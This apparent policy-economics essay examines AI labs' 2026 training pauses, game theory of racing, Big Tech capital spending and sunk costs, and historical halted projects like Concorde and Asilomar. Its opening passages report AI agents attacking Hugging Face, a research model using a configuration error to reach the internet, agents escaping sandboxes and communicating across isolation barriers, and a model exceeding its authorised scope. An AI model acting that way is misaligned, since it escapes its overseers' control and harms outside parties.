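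Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring is a larger and more lasting expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research".

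OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped again. During this pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments. The agents broke out in several ways and also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI found and fixed these flaws within the eleven days before it resumed.

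OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But by December, government testers were already reporting on its successor.

In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, a position that Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "a bit of a script flip". About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training. Unlike that pause, the November delay was not prompted by an incident, according to Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. By then it had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and had recently paused the general release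 of new ones. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

Both companies stayed in the market despite this. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of Losing Control"), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed its next model.

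### What they promised

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise, which was to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February removed this unconditional pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

By September, employees of AI companies, and some of the companies themselves, had backed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to it in his essay of 12 September and used its phrase for his own plan. Pacing, as he defined it, does not mean halting training. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He wrote that they now have more to study,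 and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would be a much smaller sacrifice than slowing research, and it would not prevent accidents inside the laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began.

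On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic began working with evaluators from METR in October. The newsletter writer thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

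By 30 November the two companies disagreed over who should set the limits. Amodei wanted a law and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

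Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on the limits among themselves, with no specific role for government. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for violations. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, but its chief scientist has admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies. The plan is consistent with Brockman's political donations, since a company can want its rivals to slow down without wanting legislators to decide how.

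### Why ask to be slowed down?

The companies themselves cite danger as the reason for restraint. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that believes this expects to be harmed too, if only because governments would shut it down afterwards.

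A less flattering explanation is that the leading companies want to stay ahead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. A voluntary slowdown might also delay harsher laws, such as the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Others suspected that Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock market listing, which followed on 19 November.

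The remaining explanation is that every developer would like to spend less on the race, but each would lose too much by dropping out on its own. Rajan doubts that any winner could stay ahead permanently. He expects a leader to gain a month or two before others catch up, and notes that most businesses cannot yet make full use of the models they have. If he is right, developers are paying enormous sums for short-lived leads.

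The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two companies, A and B, share a market worth $100 billion a year. Racing costs a company $30 billion a year, and going slowly costs $10 billion. If both move at the same speed, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets $80 billion in sales. Each cell gives A's yearly profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
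|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 40, 40 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 20, 20 |

In a simple model, two AI companies would rather slow down together and earn $40 billion each than race and earn $20 billion each. But each earns $10 billion more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Promises won't change that, but a fine of more than $10 billion for racing would.

Now suppose each company also expects to suffer $15 billion of harm if anyone races, because one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If both slow down, each still earns $40 billion. A company that races alone now earns $35 billion, companies that race together earn $5 billion each, and a company that slows down alone loses $5 billion. A company that is sure its rival has slowed down will do the same without any fine, but if it is unsure, it will probably race. It needs a way to see what is happening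 inside the other company, which embedded evaluators are meant to provide. Fear of disaster therefore makes an agreement much easier to keep, provided the fear is strong enough and both companies share it.

If other developers take *X* billion dollars of the market while A and B go slowly, A and B each earn (100 − *X*)/2 − 10 billion. Leaving the danger aside, going slowly is more profitable than racing only if *X* is below 40. So even leaders who sincerely want to slow down have a commercial reason to hold back everyone behind them. Amodei's support for keeping advanced chips from China is consistent with all three explanations, so we can infer little about his motives from it.

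### What would tell them apart?

Companies that slow down alone, at a real loss to themselves, are probably worried about danger, because going slowly alone is the worst outcome in both versions of the example. OpenAI has slowed down alone twice, and Anthropic is doing so now. But the pauses were short, and a company whose agents have just broken into another business has to show regulators and customers that it is responding. It would be stronger evidence of worry if a developer stayed stopped while a rival overtook it. Anthropic's February policy suggests that it does not intend to do this.

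We can test whether the leaders are protecting their position by looking at whom their proposed rules would bind. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, and he wants public agencies to have the power to block training. Both rules would restrict the most advanced companies the most, which counts against the idea that he only wants to hold back followers, though Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. Musk's support also fits this explanation poorly, since xAI trails the two leaders, but he did not expect research to slow.

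If companies mainly wanted relief from the race, they would cut their spending once a joint slowdown began. No joint slowdown has begun, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the big developers are still investing heavily. Competition law is one obstacle to a joint slowdown, because rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

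Concern about danger seems to best explain when the companies stopped, since OpenAI's pauses came soon after its agents escaped. They seem to have started again so quickly because each feared being the only one to slow down.

### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI does not publish audited revenue figures, and press reports conflict. They put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, near $70 billion at the end of September (from unnamed sources) and about $50 billion through November. The reports probably did not all measure the same thing, because otherwise revenue fell by more than a quarter in two months. Without the September figure, OpenAI's revenue grew by about a quarter in the three and a half months that included most of its restraint.

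This does not show that long pauses are cheap. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and it released Astra between the two training pauses. A company that pauses training in September does not lose revenue until months later, when customers compare its products with newer ones. OpenAI's revenue might also have grown faster without the pauses, and the company describes the September pause as a real competitive cost.

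How much a company loses by pausing also depends on how long it pauses. If free models are about seven months behind in ordinary work, as they were on the British government's hacking tests, a company that stopped improving its models for that long while others continued would be charging for something that others give away. A pause of two weeks, or of eleven days, is much shorter than the month or two that Rajan expects a lead to last.

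Investors have had little chance to react. Anthropic repeatedly warned them before its listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares started at $83, fell below that in late November, and rose on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. Amodei says he will extend the delay if the safety work is not good enough by January. If the delay lasts well into 2027 while OpenAI keeps training, Anthropic's sales and share price will be much better evidence of what restraint costs.

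## Does the money already invested lock AI development in?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026, but the companies that supply computing power kept building. After reporting third-quarter results in October, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $720–740 billion on capital assets that year. This spending does not settle whether AI development will be restrained. Past spending is a poor reason to continue anything, but it can make stopping very hard for the people who spent the money, lent it or planned their work around it.

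### Who is paying?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists each company's spending plans. The quarterly figures below come from the Financial Times, as reported by Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure (capex).

| Company | Capex planned for 2026, $bn | Capex, July–September, $bn | Free cash flow, July–September, $bn | Free cash flow, twelve months to September, $bn |
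|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 | +19.7 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 | About +85 with Meta |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 | (see Microsoft) |
| Total | 720–740 | 207 | −26 | +62 |

Amazon's free cash flow of −$42.4 billion covers twelve months (Amazon, 2026), while Alphabet's −$9.1 billion covers three, though news stories often put the two figures side by side. Over twelve months, Alphabet's free cash flow was $19.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

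Cash flow worsened quickly. In the twelve months to June, Amazon's outflow was only $7.6 billion (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet's quarter was unusually bad because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026) and put $3.2 billion into inventory, including AI chips for sale. Without those two payments it would have nearly broken even.

None of the four companies publishes an exact figure for its AI spending. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of third-quarter spending, or about 65 percent if the total includes finance leases. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. Counting 65 percent of Amazon's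 plan and 90 percent of the other three companies' plans gives roughly $600 billion for AI in 2026. This estimate is probably a little high because ordinary cloud customers use some of the same buildings.

Most of the money has come from the companies' own businesses, but they are borrowing more. These four and the software company Oracle sold $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24 (2026). That equals about two-fifths of the four companies' capex over the same period, which was more than $515 billion. The share of capex paid for with bonds is lower, because the $218 billion includes Oracle's bonds and companies keep some of the proceeds as cash. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter.

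Some debt doesn't appear in these figures. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors will provide most of the money, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. According to Sky News Arabia, a Brookings Institution study finds that such joint ventures and private credit funds make it hard to tell who would bear the losses.

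Investors became nervous in October. Meta's shares fell more than 7 percent the day after its results (finanzen.at, *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?*, 2026). A week later, Alphabet's shares fell 12 percent, their worst day ever, and Amazon's fell as much as 7 percent in late trading (CNA, *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*, 2026). Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over in the quarter, rose about 4 percent in late trading (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The economist Krugman says shares in such companies have fallen 27 percent since their peak and that insuring AI companies' bonds against default has become much more expensive.

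The share prices did not change the spending plans much. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late, and Meta raised the low end of its planned range. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027.

### How large is this by historical standards?

The table shows each project's spending in its most expensive year as a share of the country's GDP that year. Both amounts are in the money of the time, so they don't need adjusting for inflation. The older figures are rounded, and the railway figures are the least certain. American GDP for 2026 is an estimate.

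| Project | Peak year | Spending | GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | $0.94 billion | $224 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1966 | $3.0 billion | $815 billion | 0.4% |
| US interstate highways | 1964 | $2.9 billion | $686 billion | 0.4% |
| US telecom networks | 2000 | $120 billion | $10.3 trillion | 1.2% |
| US railways | 1882 | About $400 million | About $12 billion | About 3% |
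| British railways | 1847 | £44 million | About £620 million | About 7% |
| Four AI builders, all capex | 2026 | $730 billion | About $32 trillion | 2.3% |

The American railway figure assumes about $35,000 for each of the 11,600 miles of track laid that year. The highway figure adds the states' one-tenth share to the federal money. The AI row includes spending abroad and on things other than AI, but leaves out builders such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88 billion this year. The share is about 1.9 percent if only the $600 billion for AI is counted.

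AI investment takes five or six times as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks, but a smaller share than the railways did. The railways and the telecom networks are the closest comparisons, because private investors paid for both and expected a profit. Both booms ended in a crash, with British railway investment falling by more than half within three years of 1847 and American telecom companies cutting theirs by about half between 2000 and 2003. Nobody ordered these cuts, and the size of the investment did not keep it going once investors stopped expecting a profit.

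### Why past spending should not count

A cost is sunk when no later decision can recover it. Suppose a company has started a project. Let *B* be what the finished project will be worth, *F* the money still needed to finish it, and *A* what the company could get by abandoning it now, for example by selling the land. It should continue if

*B* − *F* > *A*

The money already spent isn't in the formula, because the company has lost it either way.

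Past spending does, however, reduce the amount still to pay. Starting a $10 billion data centre makes sense only if it will be worth more than $10 billion. Once the company has spent $6 billion, $4 billion remains to pay, and the unfinished building might sell for $1 billion. Finishing it then makes sense if it will be worth more than $5 billion. A company can therefore be right to finish a project it was wrong to start, and part of what looks like stubbornness is sensible.

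This reasoning applies to the building, and a finished data centre can do many kinds of work. It would justify completing the half-built data centres during a pause in training, but not using them to train a more capable model.

### How lock-in arises all the same

Managers often refuse to admit a loss. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between a company's divisions. When the first investment had gone badly, students who had made it themselves gave that division more money than students who had inherited it. Accounting rules also encourage companies to keep going. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) explains that a company pays for a data centre while building it but charges the cost against profits over many years. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion and charged only $8.4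 billion of depreciation. A company that abandoned its data centres would have to report most of the remaining cost as a loss at once, while one that keeps going can hope revenue catches up.

Debt works differently, because it can make gambling attractive to a company's owners. Suppose a company owes $10 billion and its assets are worth $8 billion. If it sells them, the lenders get everything and the owners get nothing. If it instead bets the assets on a plan that has an even chance of being worth $14 billion or nothing, the expected value is $7 billion, so the bet loses $1 billion on average. But the owners have an even chance of keeping $4 billion. Heavily indebted data-centre builders could come to resist a pause for the same reason. Alphabet has little reason to, since it had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

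Suppliers and regions make plans that depend on future orders. By the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that have not begun and other obligations. The total of $1.08 trillion stretches past 2031, as Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). This money has not been spent yet, but it is owed to suppliers that have hired people and borrowed because they expect to receive it. Some suppliers also help finance their customers. Finance.ua reports that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to sell $95 billion of securities.

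Data centre construction doesn't always have local support. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants a pause on new data centres, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). A finished data centre employs few people compared with a car factory and competes with households for electricity, so it is unlikely to win the local loyalty that shipyards and aircraft plants have.

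### Does American growth depend on AI?

National governments may fear a recession more than the loss of any particular data centre. How much they should fear a recession depends partly on how much of recent growth came from AI, and economists disagree widely about that. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Barclays puts AI investment at about a quarter of growth over a recent year. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed almost nothing in 2025.

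Much of the gap comes from imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and then subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of that buys chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60 and American GDP rises by $40.

As a hypothetical example, suppose American GDP is $31 trillion and grows by 2 percent, or $620 billion, while AI investment rises by $310 billion. If imports are ignored, AI appears to account for half of all growth. But if 70 percent of the new equipment comes from abroad, AI's contribution is $93 billion, or 15 percent. Furman's 92 percent figure did not subtract imports, and it included a lot of software unrelated to AI. He added that growth without the boom would not have been near zero, because interest rates and electricity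 prices would have been lower and other investment higher.

Growth also depends on how fast spending rises, so AI investment can stop adding to it even without a pause. If the four companies spend $730 billion again in 2027, AI investment will add nothing to that year's growth, although activity will stay as high as before. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028.

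### Would a stop cause a recession?

If AI is a bubble, which Krugman does not claim, he thinks its bursting "will almost surely cause a recession". He is unsure how deep the recession would be but leans towards one worse than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. He argues that even a short recession would leave unemployment high for several years, because economies have recovered slowly from past bubbles.

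Furman is less worried. Sky News Arabia, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says he thinks that a 30 percent fall in share prices and a complete halt to data-centre construction would not be enough by themselves to push the United States into recession, because so much of the equipment comes from abroad.

Capital Economics' forecasts are milder still. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, around a seventh of a normal year's growth. His colleague Stephen Brown expects builders to finish projects already under way, which would spread the slowdown over time. He also notes that technology companies have hired few people, so they have few to lay off. The firm thinks Taiwan and Korea would suffer more because they supply the equipment.

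These forecasts differ partly because they assume different events. Brown assumes that demand for AI services holds up, while in Krugman's bust investors discover that demand will never be high enough to repay their investment. A pause in training would fall between the two. Customers could go on paying for existing models, as Brown assumes, but investors who had paid for a share of much better models would probably sell, and households whose savings had shrunk would spend less. Brown lists falling share prices, tighter credit and limits on building data centres as risks to his forecast.

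The largest unknown is debt. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, another economist quoted in the Journal's report, warned that lenders could lose up to $2 trillion if borrowing for data centres grows as expected and the boom then collapses in about two years. The federal government would have less room to respond than in 2008, because its debt is now more than 100 percent of GDP, compared with about 35 percent before that crisis. If these warnings are right, a stop might cause a worse recession the longer the boom continues, so fear of a recession is a better argument for stopping early than for never stopping.

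A recession would add substantially to the cost of a pause. If it left American output 2 percent lower for two years, it would cost 4 percent of a year's output, nearly as much as a one-year delay in AI's benefits would cost on the IMF's forecast. But the recession Krugman describes would follow a bust whatever governments do about AI safety. The cost of a pause should include only a recession that would not otherwise have happened, or the effect of bringing one forward.

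### Large projects that stopped anyway

#### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, and the government agreed to pay most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract. By early 1971 the programme had cost about $1 billion, airlines had reserved 122 aircraft, and no prototype had flown. Opponents objected to the noise, the possible damage to the upper atmosphere and the use of public money for a commercial aircraft.

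The Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding that March, and the programme ended. This happened even though the region badly needed the project, since Boeing had already cut its Seattle workforce by more than half, and even though Washington State had two of the most powerful senators in the country. In May the House of Representatives voted to revive the airliner, but by then Boeing wanted at least $500 million extra to restart, and the Senate refused.

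#### The Superconducting Super Collider

The collider was a particle accelerator in Texas, designed to send protons round a ring 87 kilometres long. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion by 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel dug. Finishing it would have cost about $9 billion more, so by the sunk-cost formula it was worth finishing only if the physics was worth at least that much. Physicists had argued that stopping would waste the $2 billion already spent, but the new Congress rejected this argument, partly because it wanted to show that it could cut spending.

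#### The Washington State reactors

In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington State began five nuclear reactors at once, expecting electricity demand to keep growing about 7 percent a year. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion, while demand grew far more slowly. The group gave up two reactors in January 1982 and soon halted two more, which were about 65 and 75 percent complete. Only one of the five produced electricity.

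The group had borrowed $2.25 billion for the two abandoned reactors, and in 1983 it defaulted on all of it, then the largest default by an American public body. The state's supreme court had ruled that the utilities didn't have to make the payments because they had no authority to promise them. Customers elsewhere in the region went on paying for the two half-built reactors for decades. The projects depended on debt, so they continued while lenders would provide more and ended when interest rates rose and the lenders lost confidence. A similar loss of credit seems the most likely way for AI construction to stop suddenly.

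#### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Its development was expected to cost around £160 million but ended up costing over £1 billion. Only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines. Economists still use the term "Concorde fallacy" for spending more on a failing project because of the money already spent on it.

But the fallacy doesn't explain Concorde's survival very well. The 1962 treaty had no withdrawal clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue in the International Court of Justice and win heavy damages. Stopping would have cost a great deal and left Britain with no aircraft. In the formula, *A* was strongly negative, so continuing looked reasonable even when *B* was small. American politicians could cancel their airliner because they owed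 nothing to a foreign partner.

The AI industry is in some ways closer to Concorde, because Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of obligations are promises to other parties. A government that ordered a pause could release companies from such contracts or compensate suppliers, but companies that paused by choice would have to pay or renegotiate.

These cases show that a project can be stopped after heavy spending, but not how often that happens, because people remember them for having been stopped. All three also depended on public money or public guarantees, and none was earning anything. Congress could end the airliner or the collider with one vote. AI has thousands of investors and paying customers, so to stop it a government would have to forbid training, not just decline to fund it.

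### Chips that lose their value

A railway line or a fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which the company expects to last 7 to 40 years.

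Suppose Alphabet spends $65 on servers and $35 on buildings, and the servers lose value evenly over six years and the buildings over twenty. After three years the servers are worth $32.50 and the buildings $29.75, a total of about $62. After six years the servers are worth nothing and the buildings $24.50. So the investment loses about three-quarters of its value within six years even if nobody restrains AI. Amazon has shortened the assumed life of some of its servers to five years, so six years may be too long.

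Lock-in of this kind fades unless companies keep renewing it, and at the moment they are renewing it very quickly. Fitzgerald puts everything the four companies have ever spent on capex at just over $2 trillion. They spent about a quarter of that in the first nine months of 2026. The amount at stake in a pause is therefore much larger than it was two years ago, and it would fall within a few years if spending stopped. (A pause might slow the fall a little, because older chips would stay useful for longer if there were no larger models to train.)

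#### How much computing would a pause idle?

Since a company that stops training can use its chips to serve customers, a pause would idle less hardware than people might expect. To estimate how much, let *f* be the fraction of AI computing that frontier developers use, *r* the fraction of their computing that goes to research and training, and *t* the fraction of that research which a pause would forbid. The share of all AI computing that a pause would free is

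*f* × *r* × *t*

Nobody publishes these fractions. For *r*, Gan's model of an AI company uses one half, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing budget on research in 2024. The value of *t* depends on the rules of the pause, which would probably allow safety research, small experiments and fine-tuning. The other values below are guesses.

The last column shows how long demand would take to absorb the freed computing if it grew by 39 percent a year, as AWS's sales did in the third quarter. In the middle case, moving 18 percent of all computing to other work increases the computing available for that work by 0.18 / 0.82, or 22 percent, which demand would absorb in about seven months.

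| Case | *f* | *r* | *t* | Share of computing freed | Time for demand to absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 3 months |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 18% | 7 months |
| High | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% | 21 months |

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and Amazon says customers take up new capacity almost as fast as it installs it. Even so, the times in the table may be too short. OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers of the cloud companies, so part of AWS's growth comes from the training that a pause would stop. Some customers may also be buying computing now because they expect better models soon.

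In most versions of this estimate, the chips already installed would be put to other uses within a year or so, and the loss would come mainly from fewer orders for new chips. If the freed computing could meet seven months of growth in demand, cloud companies could stop expanding for that long without turning customers away, and a chipmaker whose sales depend on expansion would lose much of its revenue in the meantime. Nvidia and its suppliers in Taiwan and Korea therefore have more to lose from a training pause than the companies that have already bought their chips. Alphabet's share of that loss would depend on its purchase commitments.

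## Is restraint easier before a technology's value is realised?

If each year of investment makes AI harder to stop, the best time to restrain it would seem to be early, before anyone has built or earned much, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained the difficulty with acting early in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

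### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's example, recounted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee smog or the harm from lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but too much depends on cars to change them quickly. Collingridge called this entrenchment, where other technologies adjust to the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

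Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI data centres show most of these signs, but AI models don't. A company can take down a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, although nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded.

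Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much to spend on it. He also thinks ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than their great-grandparents could forecast the effects of the first cars.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson describes the dilemma as a tendency with many exceptions. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as burning fuel or leaking a known chemical, and regulators have handled these cases fairly well. They had more trouble when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, such as CFCs. Parson puts AI in another difficult group, technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different activities. A rule about "AI" can therefore easily cover too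 much or too little.

### Expectations come before value

A technology with no users may still have backers who expect it to make them rich. Collingridge described one way such expectations drive construction, the "hedging circle". Planners forecast generous growth in electricity demand and build power stations in case they need them. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. This doesn't always happen. Washington State utilities began five reactors, and demand then grew far more slowly than they had expected. Companies that build data centres ahead of demand are taking a similar risk.

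In the rule for holding back, the gain *g* therefore has two parts:

*g* = *r* + *e*

Here *r* is what an actor already earns from the technology and *e* is what it expects to earn from improving it. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion a year and sees a 20 percent chance that better models will bring in another $200 billion. Then *r* is 10, *e* is 40 and *g* is 50. If the company lowers its estimate of that chance to 5 percent, *e* falls to 10 and *g* to 20, while *r* stays at 10.

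A ban on AI would eliminate both *r* and *e*, but a pause in training would mainly threaten *e*. If rivals kept training, the company would also lose some of *r*. Entrenchment in Collingridge's sense protects *r*, so it is a stronger obstacle to withdrawing existing AI than to delaying future AI.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Her instructor telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object, and Mertz gave up the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria a drug resistance they did not already have, or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass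 between bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists had never before voluntarily adopted a moratorium in a new field of research.

About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, the following February. On the last morning, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a large majority voted that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

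Parson explains that control was easy because the field was small, its members knew one another, and public money paid for most of the work, so funders could attach conditions. But so little was known that he thinks the good outcome could reflect either sound judgement or luck.

No company was selling a product of recombinant DNA yet, but some people already expected to sell one. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Stanford's licensing manager read a newspaper article in May 1974 about bacteria that might make insulin. That November, during the pause, the university applied for a patent on work by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer cofounded Genentech in 1976. The expected commercial value did not prevent the pause, perhaps because few scientists knew about the patent application.

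The prospect of insulin soon put the rules under strain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach, and destroyed them only later. The rules were strictest for natural genes from animals and viruses, so Genentech's scientists got round them legally by building the insulin gene from chemicals. Their success in September 1978 won Genentech a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly.

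The NIH then loosened its guidelines in stages, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out:

- December 1978: a general revision, after officials had found the first version unnecessarily restrictive.
- January 1980: weaker containment for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used.
- July 1981: an exemption for research with K-12.
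- April 1982: a broader revision, which the advisory committee had approved by 17 votes to 3.

The timing suggests that commerce pushed the rules aside, and Yi thinks that campaigns for deregulation and private ownership contributed. But scientists had also discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot process, which meant a bacterium was less likely to produce a dangerous animal protein by accident. The feared harms had not appeared, and by 1982 many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Because commercial interest and reassuring evidence grew at the same time, we can't tell from this case whether commerce would have overcome the rules if the danger had turned out to be real.

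Some controls that were adopted early survived after commercial money arrived. The NIH committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary for institutions it funded. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had written its own rules, and in 1982 Biogen was still negotiating with the city for permission to grow engineered bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that in June of that year a technician poured five gallons of the bacteria down a sink, and Biogen's president ended up taking samples from the sewers. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, including a total moratorium, but none reached a floor vote in either house, and it never gained any control.

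### Project Plowshare

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission began Project Plowshare, a search for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions. Its supporters, including Edward Teller, who promoted the idea to Alaskans, hoped to dig harbours and canals and release natural gas from dense rock more cheaply than with ordinary methods.

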